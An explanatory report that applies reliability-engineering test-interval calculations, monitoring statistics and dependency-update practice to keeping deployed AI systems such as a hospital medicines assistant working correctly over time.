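A guardrail that has stopped working can look the same as one that has had nothing to block. Engineers have the same problem with emergency valves and other protective devices, and they have worked out how the time between tests affects the protection a device gives. Their calculations also apply to filters and document indexes, but they require an estimate of how often faults arise, and engineers disagree about whether software has a fault rate.

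### Hidden faults in protective devices

Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a storage tank in *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD*, teaching material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. A control system regulates how fast the tank fills. If it fails, a separate protective system with its own level sensor should close a shutdown valve before the tank overflows. The valve normally stays open, so nobody can see whether it is stuck until the next test or emergency.

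Engineers rate such a device by its average probability of failure on demand, the chance that it will not work when someone needs it. This equals the average share of time the device is down. For the output filter in the hospital's medicines assistant, "down" would mean that it lets through doses above the maximum.

Testing matters more for the filter than for the valve because a broken filter is harder to notice. If the valve sticks in an emergency, the tank overflows, which is hard to miss. An answer with an excessive dose that gets past a broken filter looks like any other, so the fault may last until the next test even if the filter should have acted many times by then.

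### From fault rate to time down

Suppose faults in the filter arise at random, at an average rate of r per year. Hospital staff test the filter every T years, the test finds any fault, and they repair it at once. The share of time the filter is down follows in three steps:

1. The chance that the filter still works at time t after a test is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718.
2. The average of this chance over the whole interval, from 0 to T, is (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT).
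3. The filter is down for the rest of the time, so the average share of time down is U = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT).

When rT is small, U is close to rT/2. A fault is about equally likely to arise at any point between two tests, so on average it lasts half the interval.

If the filter breaks once a year on average and is tested yearly, r and T are both 1, and U is 1 − (1 − 0.368) / 1, or 37%. With monthly tests, rT is 1/12 and U is 4%. The shortcut rT/2 gives 50% and 4.2%, so it is accurate only when the filter is tested much more often than it breaks.

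### Stale documents

The same formula gives the share of an index that is stale, with revisions in place of faults and refreshes in place of tests. A document in the index is correct until its publisher revises the original, then stale until the next refresh. Cho and Garcia-Molina (1999), in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, studied this problem for local copies of outside data and checked their analysis against data collected from 270 websites over more than four months.

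| Time between tests or refreshes | Filter that breaks once a year on average: time down | Guidelines that change every two years on average: share stale |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 37% | 21% |
| Three months | 12% | 6% |
| One month | 4% | 2% |
| One week | 1% | 0.5% |

Refreshing each document in proportion to how often it changes can leave an index more outdated than refreshing all documents equally. Suppose one document changes once a year and another 12 times a year, and staff have time for 13 refreshes a year. If they refresh the slow document once and the fast one 12 times, each is stale 37% of the time. If they divide the refreshes equally, the slow document is stale 7% of the time and the fast one 54%, an average of 31%. Extra refreshes of the fast document achieve little because it soon changes again.

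That average gives both documents equal weight. If the faster-changing one lists drug recalls, the hospital should not accept a copy that is wrong half the time, and the assistant would do better to check the original for every question.

### Choosing an interval

Rearranging the shortcut gives the test interval for a chosen downtime: T ≈ 2U/r. To keep the filter's downtime to 1%, the hospital would need to test it every 0.02 years, or about once a week.

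Acceptable downtime depends on how often the assistant produces something the filter should stop and how much harm that output would do. If 50 answers a year contained an excessive dose, about 18 would get through with yearly tests and two with monthly tests. With weekly tests, one would get through about every two years. These figures assume that excessive doses are no more likely when the filter is down than when it is working. Someone deliberately trying to get past a filter can keep trying until it fails, so with 4% downtime, more than 4% of attackers could succeed.

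Most tests of a fairly reliable device find no faults. With monthly tests, the hospital would see 11 or 12 clean results on average before the first failed test. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a component with two hidden faults per million hours would pass about 56 yearly tests before failing one. A long run of clean results is therefore normal and no reason to stop testing.

When a test finds a fault, the filter has been down for half the time since the previous test on average, and possibly for nearly all of it. The hospital would have to review the assistant's answers since the filter last passed a test, which is easier if tests are weekly rather than yearly.

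The formula also leaves out repair time. If each repair takes a week, an assistant whose filter breaks once a year runs without it for about another 2% of the time, unless the hospital switches the assistant off during repairs. Repairs can take that long when they depend on a supplier. Microsoft was still rolling out its fix for Copilot's handling of confidential emails a week after its service alert.

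### Faults that a test cannot find

In engineering, a proof test is a planned, periodic check meant to reveal all hidden faults, though Lundteigen and Rausand acknowledge in *Chapter 4. Testing and Maintenance* that this is not always possible. A perfect test would reproduce the conditions of a real emergency, reveal every hidden fault and introduce no new ones.

Even a reasonable test can miss a fault. The Copilot fault apparently affected only two email folders, so a customer that tested its rule with a labelled email in the inbox would probably have seen the rule work.

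Rausand and Lundteigen define a test's coverage as the share of hidden faults it can reveal in *Chapter 11. Imperfect Proof-Testing*. An operator can estimate coverage by listing the ways a part fails, how common each one is and how likely the test is to detect it. Suppose half of the hospital filter's faults are wrong thresholds, 30% are missing drugs and 20% are failures to recognise new ways of writing a dose. If the monthly test always detects the first two kinds but misses the third because it uses only last year's ways of writing doses, its coverage is 80%.

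Faults that the monthly test can't detect accumulate until someone carries out a fuller check. If the filter develops one fault a year on average, the test can detect an average of 0.8 a year, and these keep the filter down 3.3% of the time. The test misses the other 0.2 a year, which keep the filter down 17.6% of the time if nobody does the fuller check for two years. Together, the two kinds of fault keep the filter down about 20% of the time, allowing for periods when both are present. A perfect monthly test would have left it down only 4% of the time.

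Running the same incomplete test more often hardly helps, as these calculations for the same filter show:

| Automated test with 80% coverage | Full review that finds everything | Average time down |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | None for two years | 20% |
| Weekly | None for two years | 18% |
| Monthly | Every year | 12% |
| Monthly | Every six months | 8% |

Operators of industrial plants use a similar combination. Closing a shutdown valve completely may mean stopping production, so they often move it only 10% to 20% of the way. This shows whether the valve is stuck, but not whether it would close fully. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, some plants add these partial tests to become safer and keep their full tests at the same interval, while others add them to justify less frequent full tests and save money. A hospital that adds an automated test would also have to decide whether a pharmacist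 should still review the filter as often.

The result depends heavily on the coverage figure, which is usually an estimate. Coverage can also fall over time, because a fixed set of test questions represents what staff were asking at the time and becomes outdated unless someone adds new examples.

A part may also have been faulty from the beginning in a way that the test does not examine. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare include a separate term for such defects. If there were a 10% chance that the hospital's filter had one from its first day, its expected downtime with monthly tests would be about 14% instead of 4%.

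### Several guardrails with a shared weakness

A second filter should make the assistant safer. Suppose it has the same fault rate as the first, the hospital tests both on the same day each month, and an excessive dose reaches a doctor only if both are down. If their faults are unrelated, both are down about (rT)²/3 of the time, which is 0.2%, or about 20 hours a year, compared with about 15 days for a single filter.

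Many faults are related, however. Both filters may run on the same server or take their maximum doses from the same guideline. Engineers call a single event that disables several devices a common-cause failure. A simple way to include it is to assume that a share β of each device's faults affects both devices at once. The time both are down then becomes:

((1 − β)rT)²/3 + βrT/2

If β is 10%, the result is 0.19% + 0.42%, or about 0.6%. The shared faults, a tenth of the total, account for more than two thirds of the time without protection. A third filter with the same weakness would lower the result only to 0.43%, and adding more filters could never bring it below 0.42%. If every fault were shared, the pair would be down 4% of the time, the same as a single filter.

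The hospital would find shared faults sooner if it tested one filter at the start of each month and the other in the middle. This would cut the time both filters were down from 0.6% to about 0.3%, provided that staff who found a fault in one immediately checked the other for it.

Separately built software can still have related faults. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, but the programmers had made some of the same mistakes, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance.

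Hatton later analysed the same data and found that taking the majority answer of three versions was 5 to 9 times more reliable than using one. Duplication can therefore be worthwhile, even though it gives less protection than it would if the versions' faults were unrelated. Two AI filters from different companies could share a weakness if both were trained on the same public collection of jailbreaks or both depend on the same provider's model.

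### Checks by age, by condition and after a change

A maintenance schedule can also require staff to replace parts at a fixed age. Airlines once relied heavily on this approach because they believed more frequent overhauls gave better protection. But Nowlan and Heap (1978) concluded that a policy based only on a maximum age would have "little or no effect on the failure rate" (quoted in WBDG, an online guide to building design). Their report, *Reliability-Centered Maintenance (RCM)*, was prepared at United Airlines for the US Department of Defense.

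The US Navy reached a similar result with submarines. It compared the age and reliability of equipment for three years and found that overhaul time and reliability were unrelated in most cases, according to Reliabilityweb's *US Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*.

We would expect this if faults occur at random, as the formula assumes. If a part is equally likely to fail in any month, a working five-year-old part is as likely to survive the next month as a new one. Replacing it gains nothing and may introduce a fault. A fixed age limit makes sense for parts that reliably wear out.

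Reliability-centred maintenance therefore chooses a task to suit the way each part fails. Chemical Processing's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* lists the report's four kinds of scheduled task, each of which has a counterpart in the hospital's assistant:

| Task | Example for the medicines assistant |
|---|---|
| Inspect a part for signs that it is about to fail | Watch for a gradual rise in the share of harmless questions the filter blocks |
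| Rework a part before it reaches a maximum age | Retrain the filter every six months |
| Discard a part before it reaches a maximum age | Delete stored answers after 24 hours |
| Inspect a part for faults that have already happened but are not evident | Send the filter an excessive dose and see whether it blocks it |

Many caches use age limits because they are simple to run. Mao, Iyer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisiting Cache Freshness for Emerging Real-Time Applications* that age limits are impractical for applications that need very fresh data, and propose a policy that adapts to conditions. For documents, the time since the last check matters more than the time since publication. A five-year-old guideline that a pharmacist confirmed this morning is a safer source than a one-year-old guideline that nobody has checked since it came out.

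Many faults in AI systems also begin with an identifiable event, such as a new version of a tool, an edited system prompt or a provider's announcement that it will replace a model. Testing straight after the event can find these faults within hours. Suppose half of the hospital filter's faults follow changes that staff know about, and staff test the filter after each of these changes. Only the other half would go undetected until the monthly test, so downtime would fall from 4% to about 2%, the same as if the number of scheduled tests were doubled.

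Systems need scheduled tests as well as tests after known changes, because suppliers make some changes without telling anyone and new jailbreaks can appear at any time. For rented models, the probability tracking that Chauvin and colleagues developed can reveal some of the unannounced changes.

### Do software faults have a rate?

These calculations were developed for hardware, which corrodes, wears and breaks. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object to using them for software. Software faults are systematic, meaning the same circumstances always produce the same failure. A program doesn't fatigue as metal does, and its past record can be a poor guide to how reliably it will run.

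Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for four years, or 35,040 hours, without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. Industry standards differ on how to assess software reliability. DO-178C, a standard for aviation software, does not accept that software has a failure rate like that of hardware, while IEC 61508, a general standard for safety systems, recommends statistical testing.

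Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, point out that software can fail at random times because its inputs are unpredictable, though they agree that it does not wear out and that its faults are there from the start. They object that proving extreme reliability would take too much testing. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testers running a single copy would wait more than 1.1 million years on average to see one failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

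Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, accept this limit but defend statistical testing for more modest goals. They call the leap-year example a textbook mistake, because a proper test would include all the kinds of date on which the program will run. As an example of success, they cite the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency. Because a separate hard-wired system backed it up, the software only had to meet a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands, and statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that it did. In a second reply, *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) argues that Daniels and Tudor criticise the statistical model using examples that do not meet its conditions.

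A hospital could aim for the same level. A filter that missed 1 in 1,000 excessive doses would have only about a 1% chance of blocking 4,600 in a row, so blocking all 4,600 in a test would be strong evidence that the filter misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. If the hospital tested only 100 excessive doses and the filter blocked them all, the hospital could be 95% confident only that the filter misses fewer than about 3%.

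Such evidence can go out of date quickly, however. Daniels and Tudor note that it applies only to the version tested and to the same pattern of use, and that testers must normally start again after any change to the software. An operator that rents its model may not know when a change has made new tests necessary.

The dispute is mainly about mistakes already in the code, whereas decay often begins with an event outside the code, such as a revised guideline or a renamed field in the dose calculator. An operator can count these events and estimate their rate without assuming that software wears out. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made a related point in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, writing that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment.

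Regular checks make it possible to estimate r, the rate of change. The chance of finding no change between two checks is e^(−rT), where T is the time between them, so if c is the share of checks that found no change, r is approximately −ln(c)/T. If 3 of the hospital's 24 monthly checks on its filter found a new fault, c is 0.875 and r is about 1.6 faults a year. Three faults are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4 a year. With monthly tests, the filter would be down about 6% of the time at the estimated rate and 16% at the top of that range.

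A new system has no such record. Vatn's *Procedures for updating test intervals based on experience data* describes how engineers start with general figures for similar equipment and revise the test interval as results come in. An operator renting a model could start with the rate that Chauvin and colleagues observed, 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, and revise it as it learns from its own tests how many changes affect its application.

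When changes follow a calendar, the date of a check can matter more than the interval between checks. If a publisher revises a guideline every 1 January and a hospital refreshes its index every 1 December, the index is stale for 11 months of the year. Moving the refresh to 1 February would reduce that to one month, with no extra work.

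## What can monitoring detect, and what does it miss?

Monitoring means measuring a system repeatedly while it is in use. An operator can send the system test questions, track its inputs and outputs, check a sample of its real answers or collect complaints. Each method misses some kinds of decay. These are the main ones, with examples for the hospital's medicines assistant:

| Method | Example | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
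|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test questions | Ask the same 200 dosing questions every week | A change in the model, prompt or tools that affects those questions | Outdated knowledge, if the expected answers are equally old |
| Questions whose answers recently changed | Ask for a dose that a guideline revised last month | Outdated documents, stored answers or model knowledge | Faults in subjects that have not changed |
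| Guardrail probes | Give the filter an invented answer with an excessive dose | A filter that is off or wrongly set | New ways around the filter |
| Input statistics | Track the share of questions about children | New users or new kinds of question | Wrong answers to familiar questions |
| Control charts | Add up small excesses in weekly errors | A small but lasting change | Anything the charted figure does not measure |
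| Graded samples | Have a pharmacist check 50 real answers a week | Errors in actual use | Rare errors, and errors the grader does not recognise |
| User reports | Add a button for reporting a wrong answer | Problems nobody thought to test | Errors that users do not notice |

### Test questions and guardrail probes

The hospital can compare results from week to week if it sends the same questions each time, through the same route as doctors' questions. Any change in the answers then comes from either a change in the system or the model's ordinary random variation.

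Test sets also become outdated. Suppose ten of the 200 expected answers come from a guideline that its publisher has since revised. The assistant passes all ten while it uses the old guideline. When the hospital updates the index, the assistant follows the revised guideline and fails all ten, so its score drops by five percentage points even though its answers have improved.

To avoid this, a pharmacist could update the expected answers after every revision and record the old answer beside the new one. If the assistant gives the old dose, its information is outdated, whereas some other wrong dose suggests a different fault. Guan and colleagues designed their research questions in a similar way. Staff would still have to trace whether the old dose came from the index, a stored answer or the model's memory.

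A public test can also become too easy, because newer models may have learned the answers in training. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had AI models review papers submitted to a conference. Claude Opus 4.6 reported recognising 11 papers that an earlier conference had decided on, and it accepted all 11, compared with an expected five acceptances. A hospital that writes its own questions and keeps them private largely avoids this problem.

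A guardrail probe is a harmless item that the guardrail ought to block, such as the "Confidential" email, about an invented project, used to test Microsoft's Copilot. An output filter is harder to probe because the medicines assistant will normally give a safe dose when staff ask for one, so the filter will have nothing to block. Staff would need to insert a prewritten answer with an excessive dose just before the filter. They should also send some safe answers that ought to pass, or they would not notice a filter that blocks everything.

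Fixed probes cannot show whether a filter stops jailbreaks invented after the probes were written. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes using language models to keep attacking a safety system in new ways, which would supply new probes.

### How many tests are enough?

A few probes can reveal a serious failure. If a filter now misses half of what it should block, it has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of blocking ten probes in a row.

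Smaller declines take far more tests. Suppose the hospital compares this month's success rate with last month's. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power). The number of tests it needs in each month is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen significance and power. To distinguish a 95% block rate from 90%, the hospital needs 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 430 probes a month. To distinguish an 80% task completion rate from 77%, it needs about 2,900. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many tests.

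With only 50 probes a month, the hospital could reliably detect a fall from 95% to about 75%, but not a much smaller one. A report of "no significant change" from so few probes is therefore weak evidence that the filter still works as well as before.

Asking the same questions both times can reduce the number needed, because the hospital can then count only the questions whose results changed. If 5% of answers go from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, about 600 questions are enough to detect the fall in accuracy from 80% to 77%. The reduction is smaller if the model often changes its answers at random.

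### Control charts

Comparing one month with the next wastes information when a decline is slow. A control chart follows a measurement over time and raises an alarm when it moves outside set limits. One kind, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, adds up small excesses until they become convincing:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Sₜ is the running total after week t, starting from zero, and xₜ is that week's measurement. The allowance k stops ordinary variation from building up. The chart raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit, h. By default, the statistical software JMP sets the allowance halfway between the normal level and the level the user wants to detect.

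Suppose the hospital sends its filter 40 probes a week. A healthy filter misses 5% of them, or two a week on average, and the hospital wants to know if that doubles to four. It sets k at 3 and h at 4. In this run, the filter gets worse after week 4:

| Week | Probes missed | Missed minus 3 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
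| 5 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | +2 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | +2 | 5 (alarm) |

The chart raises an alarm because the bad weeks come close together. No single week is unusual enough, since even a healthy filter misses five or more probes about one week in 20.

Lowering the limit, h, speeds up detection but causes more false alarms. With h at 4, the chart takes about five weeks on average to detect a doubled miss rate, and a healthy filter causes a false alarm about once every four and a half years. With h at 2, detection takes about three weeks, but false alarms come about every ten months. These figures assume that the hospital already knows the healthy miss rate, which takes many probes to establish.

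The hospital could also update the chart after every probe. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on surgeons' results, gives the rule for yes-or-no outcomes. If p₀ is the normal failure rate and p₁ is the rate to detect, each failure adds ln(p₁/p₀) and each success adds ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), where ln is the natural logarithm. With a normal rate of 5% and a rate to detect of 10%, a miss adds 0.69 and a successful block subtracts 0.05.

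*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* reports that CUSUM detects small, gradual changes better than methods that compare successive windows of data. There is less evidence from deployed AI. In *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*, chart rules other than CUSUM detected one shift, in the outlines of the upper arm bone, at a department that uses AI to outline body parts for radiotherapy.

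*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) used CUSUM charts to track what two commercial AI products reported on past chest X-rays from the British health service. The charts stayed mostly stable. Neither product was updated during the study, so the results show that hospitals can run such charts but not that the charts would catch a bad update. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring platform.

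### Changes in the inputs

Input statistics need no correct answers. A program compares recent inputs with an earlier set and calculates whether chance could explain the difference.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 appeared. The average performance of a model used to detect 14 conditions stayed nearly level through the first wave. A test that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the change in the data, but only after a delay. Staff who monitored only performance would have missed this change in the mix of X-rays.

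A stable average can hide a decline in how well a model detects one condition. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) tracked a model's performance on chest X-rays over 18 months that included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The model became much worse at detecting enlarged hearts and stayed worse, but it became better at detecting lung opacities.

Detecting a change in the inputs can take a lot of data. When Kore and colleagues artificially changed the mix of patients, their test on 4,000 X-rays detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in those aged 65 and over only when it reached 30%. They could not fully explain the difference. With 500 X-rays, the test missed even the largest increase they tried in the share of men. A small clinic might need months to take 4,000 X-rays.

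Input monitoring can also raise alarms about harmless changes. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal numbers of two X-ray models in ways that could not change their outputs. A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, and a monitor of the outputs raised none. The researchers then altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring or brightening them. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%.

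The average change in the models' output probabilities best predicted how much their main error score would worsen, but other signals did better for other performance measures. Both models had failed the quality standard that Badea and colleagues set before the experiment, and the image changes were artificial, so the study shows what the monitors respond to but not how often a hospital would get a useless alarm.

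Kore and colleagues suggest using input drift to decide when to fully check the model. If the medicines assistant suddenly received many more questions about children, the hospital could have a pharmacist check a sample of its answers to them.

### When the grader changes

A pharmacist who grades real answers can find errors that no test question covers, but rare errors can take a long time to show up in the sample. If 1 answer in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, a weekly sample of 50 will include one about every 20 weeks. Many operators use a language model as the grader because it can check far more answers. The grader is then another dependency. If it changes, its scores can shift, and operators can mistake that for a change in the system.

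An early example involved Perspective, a Google service that scores a text's toxicity, meaning how likely the text is to drive people out of a discussion. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues used it to rescore about 99,000 text prompts that it had scored before September 2020, as reported in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the texts were the same.

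They also rescored the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that was about six months old. On the main toxicity measure, 13 models' scores changed, and one model moved from 35th place to 23rd. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that Perspective will close after 31 December 2026, with no direct help for customers moving to another service. Anyone still using Perspective to monitor a system will have to switch to another grader.

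Changes in newer graders can be larger. Guo gave different versions of the same models identical papers and instructions. The share of papers given an accepting score fell by 52 percentage points between two versions of Claude Opus and by 53 between two versions of Gemini. Telling the models that about 30% of papers are accepted did not close the gap. In a smaller comparison of 57 papers, the two Opus versions ranked the papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, but their shares of accepting scores differed by 44 points. If the hospital required a minimum score from such a grader, upgrading the grader could suddenly make many of the assistant's answers fail.

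Newer graders are not always stricter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open models scored research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, though it still wrote different comments on each. Upgrades don't reliably make graders more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive sizes of one model and successive releases of another, and found a robust gain in accuracy at only one of the steps between them.

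Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new grader with about 200 calls on known examples before using it. The right response depends on how its scores differ from the old ones:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Scores move up or down, but the order stays the same | Convert the old scores to the new scale |
| The order changes | Grade the earlier items again with the new grader |
| Most items get the same score | Do not use the new grader |

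They set the exact thresholds for this test after seeing some of their data, but the test also gave the right diagnosis for two later pairs of commercial models.

A provider may also change a grader without notice. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, checks for this by having the current grader rescore a fixed set of human-graded items at regular intervals. Changes in the monitored system cannot affect these items, so if their scores change, the grader has changed.

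In simulations with 200 such items, one regraded for every five live answers, this method detected a real change of model version in 60 of 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. Detection typically took about 500 live answers. Too few checks can lead to the wrong diagnosis. With 50 items, regraded a quarter as often, the method mistook an artificially harsher grader for a change in the monitored system in 48 of 60 runs. The human grades must also stay correct, so a revised guideline could make this set unreliable too.

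### Late outcomes and user reports

Some predictions can be checked only against what happens later. A hospital may wait days to learn whether a patient deteriorated as a model predicted, and by then staff may have acted on the prediction and changed the outcome. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. If staff prevent 30 of those cases, only 10 of the 100 warnings will appear correct.

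*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this effect. When a model's warnings raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed share of correct warnings was about 65% below its true value. A hospital that relied on the observed figure might abandon a useful model because its warnings had led to treatment that prevented the predicted outcomes.

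Withholding warnings for randomly chosen patients would give a fairer measurement but could endanger them. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented and adjust the figures to account for them. Their method worked in simulations, but it depends on knowing how well the treatment works. It also assumes that researchers have accounted for every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients, which nobody can verify.

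User reports can arrive sooner and reveal problems that an operator's tests miss, as complaints about Claude did in 2025 and 2026. But a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a system is working. A workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues warned that people tend to ignore automatic surveys or answer them only when unhappy.

Users' agreement with a system can also mislead. Luis and colleagues had staff accept or reject the X-ray products' findings in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed stable at one site and rose at the other, although the products had not changed. The researchers suggest that staff were becoming less critical, but this is tentative because each site had only four readers. A hospital that measured quality by how often doctors accept a system's findings could wrongly conclude that the system had become more accurate when doctors had only come to trust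 it more.

### False alarms

A daily test at 5% significance would raise about 18 false alarms a year. If the system developed one real fault a year, about 95% of the alarms would be false, and staff would have good reason to stop taking them seriously. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists excessive alerts and frequent overrides by staff among the warning signs that a medical AI system needs attention.

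Checking more often makes false alarms more likely unless the method accounts for repeated checks. Li tested the common practice of repeating a test at the 5% significance level each time a new result arrives. On simulated data in which nothing had changed, this raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on the other. Li's own method, which limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period however often the operator checks, raised a false alarm in about 3% of runs.

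Requiring a second test to confirm the first also reduces false alarms. If the hospital called a pharmacist only when two independent tests failed on the same day, false alarms would fall from 18 a year to about one. But if each test had an 80% chance of detecting a real fault, both would detect it only 64% of the time, so some faults would go undetected for at least another day.

### What to monitor, how often and by whom

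Rao and colleagues' survey of the field, published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six kinds:

| Kind of monitoring | Example for the medicines assistant |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether it still gives correct doses |
| Operational | Whether it answers promptly on every ward |
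| Human factors | Whether doctors understand its answers and notice its mistakes |
| Security | Whether anyone can trick it into revealing patient records |
| Compliance | Whether it still meets medical and privacy rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether its use improves patients' lives overall |

The survey reports what practitioners and researchers find difficult but does not test any methods. The difficulties in monitoring functionality included a shortage of reliable correct answers, the resources needed to track performance over long periods and the lack of agreed thresholds for action.

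Many basic questions remain open. Participants asked whether existing measurements are adequate, whether the amount of monitoring should depend on the risk, and when an AI feature in a larger product is too minor to monitor. They also asked whether checks should follow a schedule or respond to events, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Operators can use the reliability formulas to calculate how often to test a single part with a known fault rate, but most do not yet know that rate.

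Participants also asked who should do the monitoring and who should fix the problems it finds. No single party has all the necessary information. The hospital knows the correct dose and which guideline it follows, while the provider knows when it changed the model and may see the same fault affect thousands of customers.

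## How should a deployed AI system be updated and repaired?

Monitoring can show that a part needs work, but fixing or updating it can break something else. Operators of machinery reduce this risk by servicing their machines in a fixed order. For an AI system, that means listing the parts, agreeing on what will prompt work on them, testing each change, releasing it gradually and keeping a way to undo it.

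### An inventory of dependencies

An inventory lists each dependency with its exact version, the person responsible for it and its next review date. The hospital's entry for the blood-thinner guideline might list this year's edition, a pharmacist and a review date in January.

A list of a system's dependencies can easily leave out individual model calls. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for business AI systems, a single question often passes through several calls. One may check the question for safety, another may rewrite it for the search, and a third may write the answer. Each can fail separately after a change of model, so each needs its own entry in the list and its own test.

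Software packages also depend on other packages. He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, sampled GitHub projects that use npm, the main package registry for JavaScript. The median project used 11 packages directly and 150 indirectly. Nobody could keep such a list by hand, but package tools can generate a lock file, which records the exact version of every package.

### Events that should start work

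The inventory should also state which events prompt work on each part, such as a supplier's release note, a new guideline, a retirement notice or a monitoring alarm. Without such a rule, a notice can arrive without anyone acting on it. Kim found that four in five open-source applications that moved off a retired model did so only after it had stopped responding. The share was higher when the provider had given less notice.

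Model retirement is predictable enough to plan for. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), which describes a commercial question-answering product, reports a forced change of model roughly every 12 months. When the hospital adopts a model, it could therefore already schedule time to replace it.

Tools such as GitHub's Dependabot check a project's packages and open a pull request with the update when a newer version appears. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which projects with automated pull requests updated their packages 1.6 times as often as others. Developers accepted only about a third of those requests, partly because they feared an update would break something.

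### Fixed versions or automatic updates

Pinning versions keeps the behaviour that the operator tested, but also keeps outdated knowledge and any security flaws discovered since. Automatic updates bring new knowledge and fixes, but also new faults and sometimes malicious code.

An attack in March 2026 showed the danger of automatic updates. Attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that AI applications use to call models, and the code stole passwords and access keys from computers that installed it. PyPI, the main Python package registry, states in its *Incident Report* (2026) that people downloaded these versions more than 119,000 times before it blocked them, 2 hours and 32 minutes after their release. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the latest version automatically. LiteLLM's own packaged server used pinned (fixed) versions and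 was not affected, according to a company statement in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*.

The case against pinning dependencies is that people often fail to update them afterwards. Vikram, Agarwal and Padhye (2025), in *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven*, examined projects that use the 500 most popular Java libraries. More than 60% had pinned a version even though a newer, compatible one was available when the project was released. Updating would have reduced known vulnerabilities in 10% of cases and added some in 3%. In 2017 attackers stole data on more than 140 million people from the credit agency Equifax through a flaw for which a patch had been available for over two months.

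He and colleagues compared the two policies directly. They took 20,000 npm projects and simulated a year in which nobody updated anything by hand, once with the projects' real settings and once with every direct dependency pinned:

| Average per project | Real settings | Direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Links to packages that could still update automatically | 432 | 428 |
| Automatic updates | 30.3 | 24.9 |
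| Outdated direct dependencies | 6.0 | 8.8 |
| Dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 2.1 | 2.7 |

Pinning barely reduced the number of places where a malicious update could enter, because most packages were indirect dependencies that the project did not control. In projects with about 500 or more dependencies, pinning increased that number, because npm may install several versions of one package to satisfy conflicting pins. The simulation is a worst case for pinning, since a careful team would update its pins during the year. He et al. recommend that applications use a lock file, which also fixes the versions of indirect dependencies.

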